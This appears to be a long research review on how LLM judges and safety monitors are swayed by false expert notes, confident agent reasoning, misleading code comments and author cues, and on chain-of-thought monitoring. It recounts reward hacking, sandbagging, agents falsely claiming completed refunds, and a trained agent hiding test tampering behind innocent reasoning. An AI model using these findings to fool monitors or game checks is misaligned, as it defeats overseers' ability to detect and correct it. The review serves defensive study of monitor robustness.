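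This may not be a fault. Lukassen and colleagues point out that the citations were fake, and some were implausible, so distrusting them might be sound judgment. The emotional rewrites may also have made the answers less clear.

The same study also tested eight "typed decision models", which return a probability for each permitted verdict without writing any text and cost about 1/37 as much as the 2026 judges. The order of the answers biased all eight, and claims of majority support biased five. In two models adapted from Qwen3.8-27B, a claimed majority changed 26 and 27 of every 100 verdicts, beyond the changes expected by chance, compared with only 6 for Qwen3.8-27B itself. Operators therefore can't assume that a cheap filter is as resistant to bias as the model it was adapted from.

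Current judges are not stable in general either. *Jagged Judges* (2026) tested nine frontier models on 14 judging tasks, including some in safety classification and toxicity detection, and found that all nine changed their verdicts at substantial rates under perturbation and pressure.

### Judges that can check for themselves

In theory, a monitor that can look things up should be much harder to mislead. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested judges that could run code, query databases and open the files an agent had left behind. The judges were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and two open-weight models. Each judge first assessed a run three times without interference. The researchers then added a false note saying that an expert had reviewed the run and confidently reached the opposite conclusion. The judge then assessed the run three more times.

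The note led judges to reverse up to 40% of their correct verdicts, depending on the judge and dataset. In one case, the task was to move a database of 200 rows. The judge queried the new database and confirmed that all 200 rows were there, but still failed the run because the supposed expert had failed it.

In their harmful flips, the two Claude judges usually investigated much as before, reached the right conclusion, and then overrode it. This happened in 67% of Sonnet's harmful flips and 75% of Opus's. The open-weight judges more often stopped investigating too soon or made up evidence. A panel of three models, including Opus 4.7 itself, classified the flips. The Claude judges also flipped somewhat more often when they had taken more steps to investigate. That may only mean that hard cases take longer, but it doesn't support the idea that telling a judge to look harder would solve the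 problem.

The note's effect depended on its wording, in ways that fit the web-agent results. In a related test, Sonnet 4.6 had to say which kinds of error a run contained. A note asserting that an error was present changed its answers much more than a note asking it to check. Definite claims had more effect than hedged ones, and claims from an expert had more effect than claims from another model. A note that named a source but asserted nothing had about the same effect as filler text of the same length.

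The researchers put most of these notes in the judge's instructions, so those notes were not in-band persuasion. When they put the note inside the record, as though the agent had written it, it had roughly half the effect. A claim therefore seems to sway a monitor somewhat less when it visibly comes from the agent. This may not hold when an agent delegates work to a sub-agent, because the agent's claim then passes for the user's request.

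On most tasks, false claims of failure misled the judges more than false claims of success, so the judges were easier to talk into a false alarm than into a miss. The exception was SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs for agents to fix, where false claims of success misled them more. This exception matters because so many agents write code. Brown and colleagues suspect that the judges had seen this well-known benchmark in training, or that the passing tests in the record made it hard to argue that the agent had failed.

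### Whether defences make judges stricter or more discerning

A defence can reduce misses just by making a judge fail more runs, including successful ones. *Gaming the Judge* therefore also measured recall, the share of truly successful runs that the judge passes. When recall falls, the false-alarm rate rises by the same number of percentage points.

The simplest defence was a warning in the judge's instructions not to trust the agent's reasoning blindly and to rely on the actions and screenshots. With the warning, invented progress raised GPT-4o's miss rate by 18 points instead of 27. The rise shrank from 7.5 points to 3 for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, but only from 36 to 32 for Pixtral-12B. Another defence, a rubric, had the judge first list what the task requires and then check each point. It helped some judges, though less consistently than the warning. Under both defences, several judges'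 miss rates still rose by 10 points or more.

Repeated voting takes the majority verdict from several independent runs of the same judge. Going from 4 votes to 32 reduced the increase in GPT-4o's miss rate under invented progress from about 93% to 84%. These look like relative increases, since 93% is close to the relative figure the paper gives for GPT-4o elsewhere. If so, and if the starting miss rate was still about 29%, the 28 extra votes lowered the final miss rate only from about 56% to 54%. They helped proportionally more against a merely confident style, where the increase fell from 23% to 15%. This is roughly as expected, because voting averages out random errors, but a judge that accepts an invented fact will tend to accept it on every vote.

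Longer deliberation helped Claude Sonnet 4 more. Raising its reasoning budget from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) cut the increase under invented progress from about 36% to 22%. These figures also appear to be relative. The increase under confident style fell from 23% to 12% with a budget of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, but larger budgets gave diminishing benefits.

Removing the reasoning prevents anyone from manipulating it, but it also reduced recall for most judges on ordinary runs, where nobody had tampered with the reasoning. For o4-mini, recall fell by 13.6 points. Precision, the share of passed runs that had really succeeded, barely improved. If o4-mini's precision had stayed exactly the same, it would have wrongly failed about 60 more successful runs while catching about 4 more failures. Honest reasoning evidently helps a judge recognise success, though these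 results don't measure how much it would help a monitor detect misbehaviour.

*Gaming the Judge* concludes that its defences mostly made the judges stricter rather than better at telling real progress from fake. The defences reduced flip rates by up to 30 or 40% in relative terms, but they also lowered recall by 10 to 20 points, and the judges that passed the fewest manipulated failures also recognised the fewest successes. This conclusion seems plausible, but the evidence is a plot of recall against flip rate, and a judge can lose some recall and still have become more discerning. To settle the matter, one would need to compare miss rates at equal false-alarm rates, as in Blackwell's test.

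*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) inserts a single fault into a correct run and compares how often a judge flags the faulty and clean versions. A small judge that saw only the customer's request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of runs with four types of fault. But these faults left the reply unchanged, so the judge saw the same text for the clean runs and could not tell them apart. When the same model had to check each step, it flagged every one of these faults and none of 100 clean runs. So a judge can catch more faults without raising more false alarms, at least at a scripted support desk where nobody argues for the faulty runs.

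For Sonnet 4.6, Brown and colleagues measured both the harm and the benefit of deferring to their note. The note always contradicted the judge's first verdict, so deferring to it helped when that verdict was wrong.

| Defence | Correct verdicts that the note overturned | Wrong verdicts that the note corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| Warning that earlier reviews may be unreliable | 5% | 12% |
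| Checklist that demands evidence for each requirement | 16% | 19% |
| Guidance drawn from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Second check on verdicts of failure | 16% | 29% |

The paper stresses that the warning prevented more helpful corrections (18 points) than harmful flips (13 points). But it prevented a larger share of the harmful flips (72%) than of the helpful corrections (60%), a little better than ignoring the note at random. Also, only about a third of the helpful corrections came from better investigation. The figures for the warning and the guidance are probably optimistic, because the researchers wrote both knowing what kind of false claim the judge would face.

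The evidence checklist did surprisingly little. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had more success with a stricter version. Their five small judges compared summaries of the same document, mostly pairs with the same content. A more confident tone in one summary moved 4 to 11% of verdicts towards it. When the judges first had to write down quoted evidence, and then score using only those notes, the shift fell to between 0 and 2%. Asking them to reason through a list of criteria without fixing the evidence first made it *worse*, at 8 to 14%. Hwang and colleagues saw something similar when they asked a judge to explain its reasoning before scoring, because the persuasive language tended to end up in the explanation. (Telling the same judge to ignore persuasion weakened some appeals and not others.)

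Perhaps fixed notes reduce the influence of tone because a judge can't quote tone as evidence. They may help less against a false expert, since Sonnet often had the right evidence and overrode it. Part of the improvement that Tapwal and colleagues reported also came from judges declaring more ties. A tie was correct for summaries with equal content, but a monitor has to allow an action, block it or pass it to someone else.

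Criteria may work better if they come from known outcomes. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) automatically refined a judge's rubric using agent runs whose true results they knew. On new runs, the share of failures that the judge passed fell from 17.3% to 11.5%, and the judge did not wrongly fail any additional successful runs. This would mean the judge got better at telling failures from successes, but the whole difference is three runs and the judge was a small 7B model, so the evidence is preliminary.

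### False claims that agents make unprompted

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers wrote the misleading text or told a model to write it. An agent's own justifications may be less persuasive, or persuasive in other ways. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined claims that agents made in simulated customer service without being told to mislead. Of 9,876 runs by models from eight families, 1,730 failed, and in 36% of the failures the agent falsely reported in its closing message that it had completed an action, such as a refund.

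Five judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, tried to tell these false successes from real ones under several kinds of instruction. None had an AUROC above 0.65. AUROC is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Runs with confident completion language received completion scores 0.27 to 0.36 higher on a 0-to-1 scale, regardless of the true outcome.

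The agent's language can't be the whole explanation. Some versions of the test removed the closing message or all of the agent's prose, and the judges still scored no higher than 0.65. In a second dataset, judges saw only the agents' calls to various apps. The best judge scored 0.54, and the judges tended to mistake a long series of actions for a successful one. Removing the agent's words doesn't help much if the judge can't work out what happened from the remaining record.

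Advani did much better with simple classifiers trained on labelled runs. They reached 0.83 on the customer-service conversations, where they weighed words and word pairs, and 0.95 on the app calls. But the agents in those runs had no reason to evade the classifiers. An agent that knew which phrases looked suspicious could avoid them, and the classifier would then have the same problem as the monitor with outdated rates in the Bayes example.

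False success was also much rarer in technical support for phones, where the simulated customer could check the state of things independently. It made up 3% of failures there, compared with 45% for airline bookings and 47% for retail. However, phone support is a single domain and may differ from the others in other ways.

A judge of whether an agent succeeded can often check a screenshot, for example to see whether the agent picked the right date, so if it accepts a false claim, it has usually ignored evidence in front of it. A monitor that checks for harm, when deciding whether to allow the deletion of `orders_eu`, may have no evidence about the owner's approval, so nothing would contradict a false claim of approval. But the monitor can demand proof before it allows anything irreversible, whereas a judge of success must reach a verdict on the record it is given. *Persuasion Attacks Can Decrease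 Effectiveness of CoT Monitoring* tested safety monitors directly and found that an agent's arguments can make a monitor more likely to approve actions that break its policy.

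## Studies of comments in code under review

The web agents in the last section kept their reasoning and their clicks in separate fields, so researchers could rewrite one without changing the other. In code, a program and its author's remarks about it share one file. These remarks, called comments, are text that the computer skips when it runs the program. Deleting them removes any justifications they contain and almost never changes what the program does (a few languages use special comments as instructions to the compiler). But it also removes information about what the code is for, and without that information a reviewer often can't tell whether the code is wrong.

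Vitale, Scalabrino and Guglielmi (2026), in *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing*, give the example of the Python line `return sorted(list)`, which puts capital letters before lower-case ones. This is a bug unless the programmer wanted a case-sensitive order, and a reader can't tell that from the line alone.

Security rules have the same problem. Suppose an engineer writes the comment below, leaves the function empty, and asks an agent to fill it in:

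```python
# Only the database's owner may delete it.
def may_delete(user, database):
    return user in database.team
```

Without the comment, this code appears to set a sensible rule that anyone on the team that runs a database may delete it, and a monitor that reads only the code would probably pass it. The comment reveals a security flaw, because the code lets people other than the owner delete the database. The comment helps because the engineer wrote it. If the agent had written both, the comment could have described the looser rule, and there would be no mismatch to notice.

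### Cues that arrive alongside the code

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, asked eight models whether functions were safe or vulnerable to attack. They kept the code the same and varied one sentence in the prompt, which described the code's author, the purpose of the review, or the result of an earlier check. Each description had a reassuring and an alarming version. The C and C++ test set contained 435 vulnerable functions and the repaired version of each.

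The table shows how many more of every 100 vulnerable functions the models flagged after the alarming version than after the reassuring one.

| Reassuring / alarming version | Average gap | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author is a security expert / a new junior developer | 11 | −4 (GPT 5.2) | 24 (Mistral Small 3) |
| Author is a long-time / first-time contributor | 15 | 0 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 46 (LLaMA 3.3) |
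| Prompt stresses the benefit of clearing safe code / the cost of missing flaws | 25 | 14 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 36 (LLaMA 4) |
| Task is to confirm compliance / to find violations | 20 | 6 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 30 (Qwen3 Coder) |
| Earlier analysis found the code safe / vulnerable | 15 | −9 (Mistral Small 3) | 41 (LLaMA 3.3) |
| Code passed / did not pass earlier checks | 12 | 0 (GPT 5.2) | 22 (Mistral Small 3) |

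None of these cues made the models much better at finding flaws. A cue that raised the detection rate typically raised the false-alarm rate by about as much. Half of the functions in the set were vulnerable, and so were 49% to 55% of the functions that the models flagged, whatever the cue. The models could hardly tell a flawed function from its repaired version, so they had very little knowledge for a reassuring sentence to override.

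The largest effects came from the task description, which the operator normally writes. Adding a sentence about the benefit of clearing safe code cut detection by an average of 25 points compared with a neutral prompt. Operators who remind a monitor that false alarms cause problems may lose far more detections than they expect. An agent is more likely to control the other cues, because the author's name and the results of earlier checks are often in the records that accompany a code change.

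Shahriar and colleagues also simulated a review pipeline in which forged details accompanied vulnerable code. The models passed between 16% (Claude) and 97% (LLaMA 3.3) of the flaws they had previously caught. A detailed warning that the submitter might have written these details cut the share to 9% for GPT 5.2 and 6% for Gemini. With the same warning, the five open-source models still passed between 39% and 88%, and Claude's share rose from 16% to 25%.

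### Misleading comments inside the code

Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, put misleading comments inside the code and found that they had almost no effect on detection. The benchmark has 100 short programs in Python, JavaScript and Java, each with one vulnerability. Eight models reviewed every program twice, once without comments and once with comments meant to stop them from finding the vulnerability.

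Claude Opus 4.6 detected 95% of the flaws without comments and 94% with them. GPT-5.2 went from 93% to 92% and Llama 3.3 from 72% to 71%, while DeepSeek-Coder-V2, the weakest reviewer, improved from 53% to 58%. The largest drop was 4 percentage points, for Perplexity's Sonar Pro, and each of these changes could easily be due to chance. Thornton also tried more elaborate comments on 30 of the programs, but they worked no better.

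The totals understate how many verdicts changed in the weaker models. With comments added, 29 of DeepSeek-Coder-V2's 100 verdicts changed, 12 from a detection to a miss and 17 from a miss to a detection. Thornton ran each prompt only once, so many of these changes may just be the model's normal variation between runs.

### Why the results differ

The choice of models can't explain the disagreement, because both studies tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3. Llama 3.3 had the largest gaps of any model for both author and earlier verdict in the first study, yet its detection rate changed by one point in the second. The results differ partly because Shahriar and colleagues compared alarming cues with reassuring ones, which allows a larger gap than Thornton's comparison of misleading comments with no comments.

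The difficulty of the task probably matters more. Most of Thornton's programs are 15 to 60 lines long and contain flaws that ordinary scanning tools can find, and the commercial models found at least 89% of them unaided. The other study uses functions from real projects, and the models were close to guessing on them. Within that study, cues about the author had about twice as much effect on flaws that require reasoning about the program's state as on flaws with a recognisable pattern (17 points versus 9).

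Comments in code can sway a judge that is unsure. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) asked six models whether solutions to programming-contest problems were correct. Without comments, GPT-4o passed 42% of the wrong C++ solutions. A comment that only declared the code correct raised this to 51%, and it raised Llama 3.1 70B's rate from 22.5% to 46%. Both judges also passed more of the correct solutions, so much of the effect was general leniency.

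Those judges are old, but newer models have a similar weakness when the code is hard. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) took functions from the same C and C++ collection that Shahriar and colleagues used and attached notes like those of a static-analysis tool, which inspects code without running it. In some notes, they falsely stated that a missing safety check was present. Compared with true notes about the same operations, these false assurances lowered detection by 13 to 19 points in four of seven recent models. False alarms about checks that were actually present never significantly lowered accuracy. When told that a check was missing, the models typically looked for it and found it, but they were more likely to accept without looking that a check was present.

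That difference matters for monitors because an agent's justification is nearly always an assurance. It is less certain how much of the drop comes from believing false claims. The true notes often pointed to the flaw, so part of the drop may come from losing a useful warning.

Thornton's weakest models don't fit the explanation based on difficulty. They missed up to 47% of the flaws in code without comments, so the comments had plenty of opportunity to mislead them, but on balance the comments didn't reduce detection. One possible reason is that a comment denying a flaw usually names it. The name might have alerted a weak model to the flaw, or the model might have just repeated it. Repetition alone could count as detection, because Thornton counted a flaw as detected if the response contained a suitable keyword. An audit found one such repetition in 14 responses to the more elaborate comments,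 but it covered only two of the stronger models.

Thornton's comments were also fixed in advance. According to Liu and Gao's review of related work, text that an attacker has refined against a reviewer can hide most flaws, while blunt claims may only make the reviewer suspicious. Thornton's result is therefore reassuring about an agent that leaves a casual false comment, but it is much weaker evidence about one that has learned from many encounters with the same monitor.

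### What stripping gains and costs

Stripping comments removes their influence. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) recommends it after an experiment with seven models and 100 real malicious scripts, but didn't measure how well it works. As few as 20 false claims of safety reduced one model's detection rate from 90% to 67%, although very large numbers of them made some models more likely to flag the code. Across all the models, detection averaged 67% without added comments, 53% when comments made up less than 1% of the file, and 99% when they made up more than a quarter. File size may explain much of that pattern, because a file must be large for a few comments to be such a small share of it, and the models missed most of the malicious scripts over three megabytes with or without comments.

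Thornton did, and advises against it. The comparison included three other defences.

| Defence | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek Chat | GPT-5.2 | Sonar Pro | Earlier misses recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 93.0% | 91.9% | 92.0% | – |
| Strip comments | 96.9% | 89.0% | 95.9% | 91.0% | 17 of 57 |
| Review with and without comments, keep all findings | 97.2% | 94.5% | 97.2% | 95.5% | 20 of 57 |
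| Add findings from static analysis | 97.2% | 96.6% | 97.2% | 96.6% | 27 of 57 |
| Warn about suspicious comments | 96.9% | 92.8% | 96.9% | 93.8% | 0 of 57 |

The main evidence against stripping comments is DeepSeek Chat's score, which fell from 93% to 89%. Thornton suggests that stripping removed context that weaker models need. However, nearly all the removed comments were misleading, so the test can't show what happens when a monitor loses honest ones. DeepSeek had also scored 89% on the bare programs, and its 4-point improvement with misleading comments could easily have been due to chance.

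The first row of the table isn't a fair baseline either. Opus appears to improve by almost 3 points with the warning about suspicious comments, even though the warning recovered none of the earlier misses. This is probably because the defences ran on about 290 cases per model, with the 30 easier programs appearing several times, while the baseline covers only 100 cases.

Static analysis worked best, but Thornton had already confirmed that such tools could find every flaw in the benchmark, so the hints in effect gave the reviewer the answer. None of the programs was safe, so the study can't show whether any of these defences causes more false alarms.

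Evidence that honest comments help reviewers is also limited. Vitale and colleagues trained two small models to repair faulty Java methods. When comments were present in both training and testing, the share of repairs that exactly matched the developer's own rose from 3.3% to 9.8% for one model and from 5.6% to 12.8% for the other. When comments were added only at testing, the shares rose only to 3.7% and 7.9%. However, the models had to repair the code, not decide whether anything was wrong with it. Another model had also written the comments from the corrected code, so they could describe the behaviour that the faulty code lacked. An agent commenting on its own flawed code may well describe what the flawed version does instead.

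The closest evidence on detection comes from Liu and Gao's notes. When they removed all statements that a check existed, the detection rate of one model, deepseek-chat, fell by 10 points on the vulnerable functions whose notes had been true. Perhaps a list of existing checks makes it easier to see which one is missing. Removing false assurances did not improve detection.

Moon and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that judges read comments as describing what the code is meant to do. When they added comments that described the wrong task, GPT-4o accepted only 61% of correct Python solutions, down from 85%. The judge was wrong to reject them, since it also had the real task description. But reading comments this way would help it notice that `may_delete` breaks the engineer's rule.

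A filter could delete only the comments that the agent added, because version-control systems record which lines existed before the agent's change. It would also have to show any older comment that the agent had edited or removed. In the example, the filter would keep the engineer's rule and delete any reassurance the agent had added. None of these studies tested such a filter, and it would help little in a new project where the agent wrote everything. There, the monitor would need to get the code's purpose from the user's request.

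### What stripping leaves behind

A simple filter that deletes only comments leaves identifiers, commit messages and the natural language in strings. These strings include error messages, log messages and, in Python, the description at the top of a function. The filter also leaves the author's name, which is outside the file. Shahriar and colleagues found that cues of this sort can shift verdicts even when there are no comments.

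Cloudflare suggests replacing variable names with neutral ones such as `variable1`, again without measuring the effect. This might make monitoring worse. When Moon and colleagues replaced names with random strings of 24 letters, Gemini 2.0 Flash passed 48% of the wrong Python solutions instead of 37%. Single-letter names made the same judge slightly stricter, but names of two letters or more made it more lenient. Renaming `owner` and `team` would also remove the information a monitor needs to check who may delete the database.

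### Judging the code before reading the comments

Another option is to have the monitor judge the code with its comments removed, then show it the comments and let it revise its verdict. The monitor can still use the information in honest comments, but it forms its own view before reading the agent's.

Liu and Gao tested this code-first order with their tool notes on deepseek-chat. When the notes were true, it raised accuracy by 5 points over showing them from the start, and no other method they tried made true notes measurably useful. It also gained about 5 points on vulnerable functions with false assurances, while checking each claim separately and showing the model which ones the code contradicted gained 13. They did not repeat the code-first test on fresh data or with other models. A reviewer may also trust a programmer's comment more or less than a tool's report.

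The order in which the monitor reads the code with and without comments may matter less than what happens when the two verdicts disagree. If the second verdict always overrides the first, a persuasive comment can still make the monitor withdraw a correct alarm. A stricter rule would let comments raise an alarm but never cancel one. The monitor would then pass `may_delete` on first reading and flag it after seeing the engineer's comment, but the agent could not use a comment to clear code that was already flagged.

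The drawback is that honest agents could no longer use explanations to clear code that looks odd but is harmless. Thornton's double review follows much the same rule, since it reads the code once with comments and once without, and keeps every finding from both readings. It caught 20 of the 57 flaws missed earlier, compared with 17 for stripping comments alone, though a second attempt would probably catch a few by luck. The benchmark contains no safe programs, so nobody can tell how many extra false alarms would come with those three additional detections.

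## Comparisons of monitors with and without the agent's reasoning

Code comments share a file with the code they describe, but a platform can store an agent's reasoning trace separately, so an operator can choose whether to show it to a monitor. In several comparisons OpenAI published in 2025 and 2026, monitors that read the trace usually did better than monitors that didn't, often by a lot. In the PyPI incident, though, Anthropic's monitor flagged far fewer actions when it could see the reasoning. Both results are probably right. Whether reasoning helps seems to depend mostly on how much the actions already reveal and whether the agent has anything to justify.

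### Why reasoning may be better evidence than an explanation

The main argument for reading the trace is that the agent doesn't write it for the monitor. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), a summary of *Monitoring Monitorability*, gives two reasons to expect candour. The trace gets no direct supervision during training, and training favours whatever reasoning leads to a high-scoring answer, so the trace tends to contain thinking that the model uses. A message saying "the owner has approved" only has to satisfy its reader, while a line in the trace such as "can't find any approval, but the name looks like staging" helps the agent decide what to do next. Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, call such traces a new and fragile opportunity for safety.

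The trace can also reveal intent, which actions often don't. A model that sandbags, or deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities, gives the same wrong answers as a model that doesn't know the right ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses this example to explain why watching actions isn't enough, although OpenAI expects actions alone to reveal many of the most destructive misbehaviours.

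Some direct evidence suggests that models' reasoning is more honest than their explanations. After an agent had finished a task, OpenAI asked it follow-up questions, such as whether it had used a hint or done anything "sketchy". Monitors improved more when they could read the reasoning that the agent wrote before replying than when they could read only the reply. OpenAI calls these results preliminary, but they suggest that an operator who removes both the reasoning and the explanations may be discarding the more reliable of the two.

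### Reward hacking during training

Reward hacking means earning a high score through a loophole instead of doing the task as intended. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) studied it in a model of the same class as o1 and o3-mini during the model's training. Each task gave the agent a partly written program and told it to make all the unit tests, which are small automatic checks of a program's parts, pass. The agent could do this by finishing the program or by tampering with the tests. In one run, it wrote in its trace that it could skip every test by adding a certain function, then added it.

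OpenAI used GPT-4o as the monitor in two versions. The behaviour-only monitor saw just the agent's actions (its code changes and commands), while the "CoT monitor" also saw the agent's reasoning. During training, the agent discovered two hacks that worked in nearly all of its training environments, and OpenAI compared how often each monitor caught them. The CoT monitor caught almost everything that the behaviour-only monitor caught, as well as many hacks that the behaviour-only monitor missed.

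The plot's band for hacks that only the behaviour-only monitor caught is barely visible, which suggests that the agent's reasoning did not often stop the other monitor from raising an alarm. But this agent was unusually open about its intentions, often writing things like "Let's hack". The plot also leaves out hacks that both monitors missed.

### Three kinds of test and one score

*Monitoring Monitorability* extended the comparison to 13 evaluations with 24 environments. In the intervention tests, researchers change the task, for example by adding a hint, and see whether the agent's answers shift. If they do, the monitor should be able to tell from the record that the change caused the shift. In the process tests, the task has only a few routes to a solution, such as a maths problem that requires one of certain theorems, and the monitor has to work out which steps the agent took. In the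 outcome-property tests, the monitor has to predict a measurable fact about the output, such as whether a coding agent cheated.

The study scores monitors with a measure called g-mean², the square of the geometric mean of two success rates:

g-mean² = (share of positive cases caught) × (share of negative cases passed) = (1 − miss rate) × (1 − false-alarm rate).

In the invented example of 1,000 actions at the start, the behaviour-only monitor scores 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76 and the full-view monitor scores 0.50 × 0.98 = 0.49, whereas plain accuracy ranked the full-view monitor higher. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0, and one that decides by coin toss scores 0.25.

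G-mean² is a much better measure than accuracy, but it can still hide the effect of an agent's persuasion. Suppose a monitor that sees only the agent's behaviour catches 80% of harmful actions and passes 60% of harmless ones, for a g-mean² of 0.48. When it also sees the agent's reasoning, it catches 60% and passes 95%, for a g-mean² of 0.57. The score rises even though the monitor misses twice as many harmful actions. That may be a good trade, depending on how much damage a miss does, but g-mean² doesn't account for that damage.

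OpenAI found that, in almost every setting, a monitor reading only the reasoning did substantially better than one reading only the actions and final output. In later runs of the same suite, reasoning-only and full-view monitors again both clearly beat behaviour-only ones. This agrees with the web-agent experiments, in which most judges recognised fewer real successes without the reasoning.

Agents that reasoned at greater length were generally easier to monitor. Monitors did better when they were larger or when OpenAI let them think for longer. When the agent was o4-mini, extra thinking time helped the monitor more if it could read the agent's reasoning. An operator whose monitor sees only the agent's behaviour may therefore gain less from using a better monitor.

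OpenAI also found that a smaller model that reasons at length can nearly match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. The smaller model needs more computing power and is slightly less capable, and OpenAI calls these drawbacks a monitorability tax. The size of the tax is uncertain because the relevant experiments trained each model only once, and one model in the series was well off the trend.

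Some results were worse than the averages suggest. Monitors did very badly on Scruples, a test of whether an agent changed its answer to please the user. Flattery may be hard to detect because the agent can give ordinary reasons for agreeing with the user, though this is only a guess.

### Why these results can coexist with persuasion

In most of these tests, the agent has no motive to argue with a monitor. An agent working on a maths problem gains nothing by misreporting which theorem it used, so its trace is more like a worker's rough notes than the salesman's pitch in Milgrom's model. The reward-hacking agent did have something to hide, but nobody had yet penalised it for admitting to a hack.

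Whether the agent's reasoning helps a monitor also depends on what the monitor is checking. If it is checking whether an agent used a hint, the reasoning trace is often the only place to find the evidence. If it is judging whether an agent should publish a package on the real internet, the alarming act is already visible in the commands, so the trace adds little except context, which may be an excuse. *CoT Red-Handed*, by Arnav and colleagues, found in 2025 that reasoning helped monitors where actions revealed little but could mislead them where the harm was plain.

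Whitmeyer's work on overreaction suggests that when an agent's actions are ambiguous, even a monitor that gives the agent's reasoning too much weight may gain from seeing it, because the actions alone tell the monitor so little. When the actions already point to the right verdict, giving the reasoning too much weight can only move the monitor away from that verdict. The average result of a test suite therefore depends on its mix of cases. A suite full of ambiguous behaviour will favour monitors that see the reasoning, while one full of blatant sabotage may not. Operators deciding whether to show a monitor the reasoning need to test on the kinds of harm they fear.

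### Training that favours innocent-looking reasoning

Monitors that read an agent's reasoning work fairly well, so a developer might want to use their verdicts in training. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent gains 1 point for passing the unit tests and loses 1 for setting off the monitor. An attempt that cheats openly earns 0, while an honest solution and an attempt that cheats without mentioning it both earn 1. On hard tasks, where honest attempts seldom succeed, training will mostly reinforce unmentioned cheating.

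In the second half of its March 2025 study, OpenAI trained one agent with a penalty for setting off the monitor and another without. The penalised agent cheated less and solved more tasks properly, but the monitor missed almost all of its remaining cheating. In one example, the penalised agent's trace opens with "Nothing problematic here" and discusses at length where a bug might lie. The agent then replaces the failing check with an empty statement and adds a comment that it is "Adjusting expectation".

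A human reading that change would see at once that the test no longer tests anything. The monitor couldn't detect this because in this experiment it read only the agent's reasoning trace, and OpenAI points out that the agent could hide a hack this way only because of that limit. The study shows that an agent can stop stating its plans while still having them, but it doesn't show that training can defeat a full-view monitor this easily.

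Developers can avoid putting strong pressure on the reasoning trace, as OpenAI advises, but weaker pressure is harder to prevent. OpenAI notes that length limits reward a model for writing less, and that a model may learn to avoid lines of thought that tend to end in low-scoring answers. In December 2025 this seemed a distant concern, because monitorability hardly changed over two large training runs and rose in the early steps.

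By 2026, researchers were trying to repair the damage. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, took a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and trained it to pass the programming tests it could see while evading a monitor that read its reasoning. The result often failed hidden tests and concealed the fact. They then trained it further, without any monitor, to write reasoning that predicts what it goes on to do. For each prompt *x*, the model writes several traces, each followed by an output. The reward for a trace *z* with output *o* is

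*r* = (1/|*o*|) × [log P(*o* | *x*, *z*) − log (average of P(*o* | *x*, *z*′) over all the traces *z*′ for that prompt)],

where |*o*| is the length of the output. Suppose a cheating patch has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.1 after each of three others. The average is 0.275, and the bracket is log(0.8/0.275), or about 1.07. If the trace were so bland that it suited honest and cheating patches alike, the probabilities would all be about equal and the reward would be about 0.

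This could fail if the model developed a private code linking traces to outputs. The full method therefore limits how much the output that follows a given trace may differ from what the model would have produced before.

| Model | Hacks caught | False alarms | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to evade the monitor | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.01 |
| Further training, no limit on drift | 54.5% | 20.1% | 0.44 |
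| Further training, with the limit | 37.4% | 3.9% | 0.36 |

Anwar and colleagues prefer the version with the limit, which also solved more problems correctly, even though g-mean² ranks it lower. They are surely right for a platform where cheating is rare, because a monitor that interrupts a fifth of the honest work is very disruptive. The monitor caught only 3.9% of the hacks by a model rewarded just for writing more, so longer reasoning explains little of the improvement. Still, the monitor misses more than 60% of hacks in the repaired model, and nobody has shown that the method would work on a large model that had learned to hide something more serious.

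In the same paper, Anwar and colleagues measured the effect of pressure to be brief. They trained GPT-OSS-120B to use less reasoning on science questions, and another model rated how complete and readable its traces were. The combined rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Further training recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. These losses are small, but the model had not been asked to hide anything.

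### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI ran the evaluation suite from *Monitoring Monitorability* on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, with Sol as the monitor for both. For most trace lengths, Astra was harder to monitor than Sol when the monitor saw only the reasoning. Astra was also harder to monitor when the monitor saw everything, but easier when the monitor saw only the actions.

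According to OpenAI, most of the loss comes from Astra writing shorter traces and leaving more of them empty, and the gap mostly closes when its traces are as long as Sol's. A trace with nothing suspicious in it is therefore weaker evidence that an action is harmless. Suppose 1 in 100 actions is harmful, and harmless actions never come with an incriminating trace. If 95% of harmful actions come with one, a clean trace lowers the odds of harm from 1:99 to 1:1,980. If only 50% do, it lowers them only to 1:198. A monitor still calibrated to the 95% rate would then underestimate the odds of harm by a factor of ten, like the out-of-date monitor in the Bayes example.

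Shorter traces only partly explain why Astra was harder to monitor. In two of the tests, one on destructive actions and one on health questions that included a patient's opinion, it remained harder to monitor even when it wrote at length. The researchers' changes to the prompt shifted its behaviour, but in its reasoning it gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". In another test, which agents could pass only by getting around a constraint, Astra often described its workaround as normal modular coding, whereas Sol more openly described bypassing the constraint.

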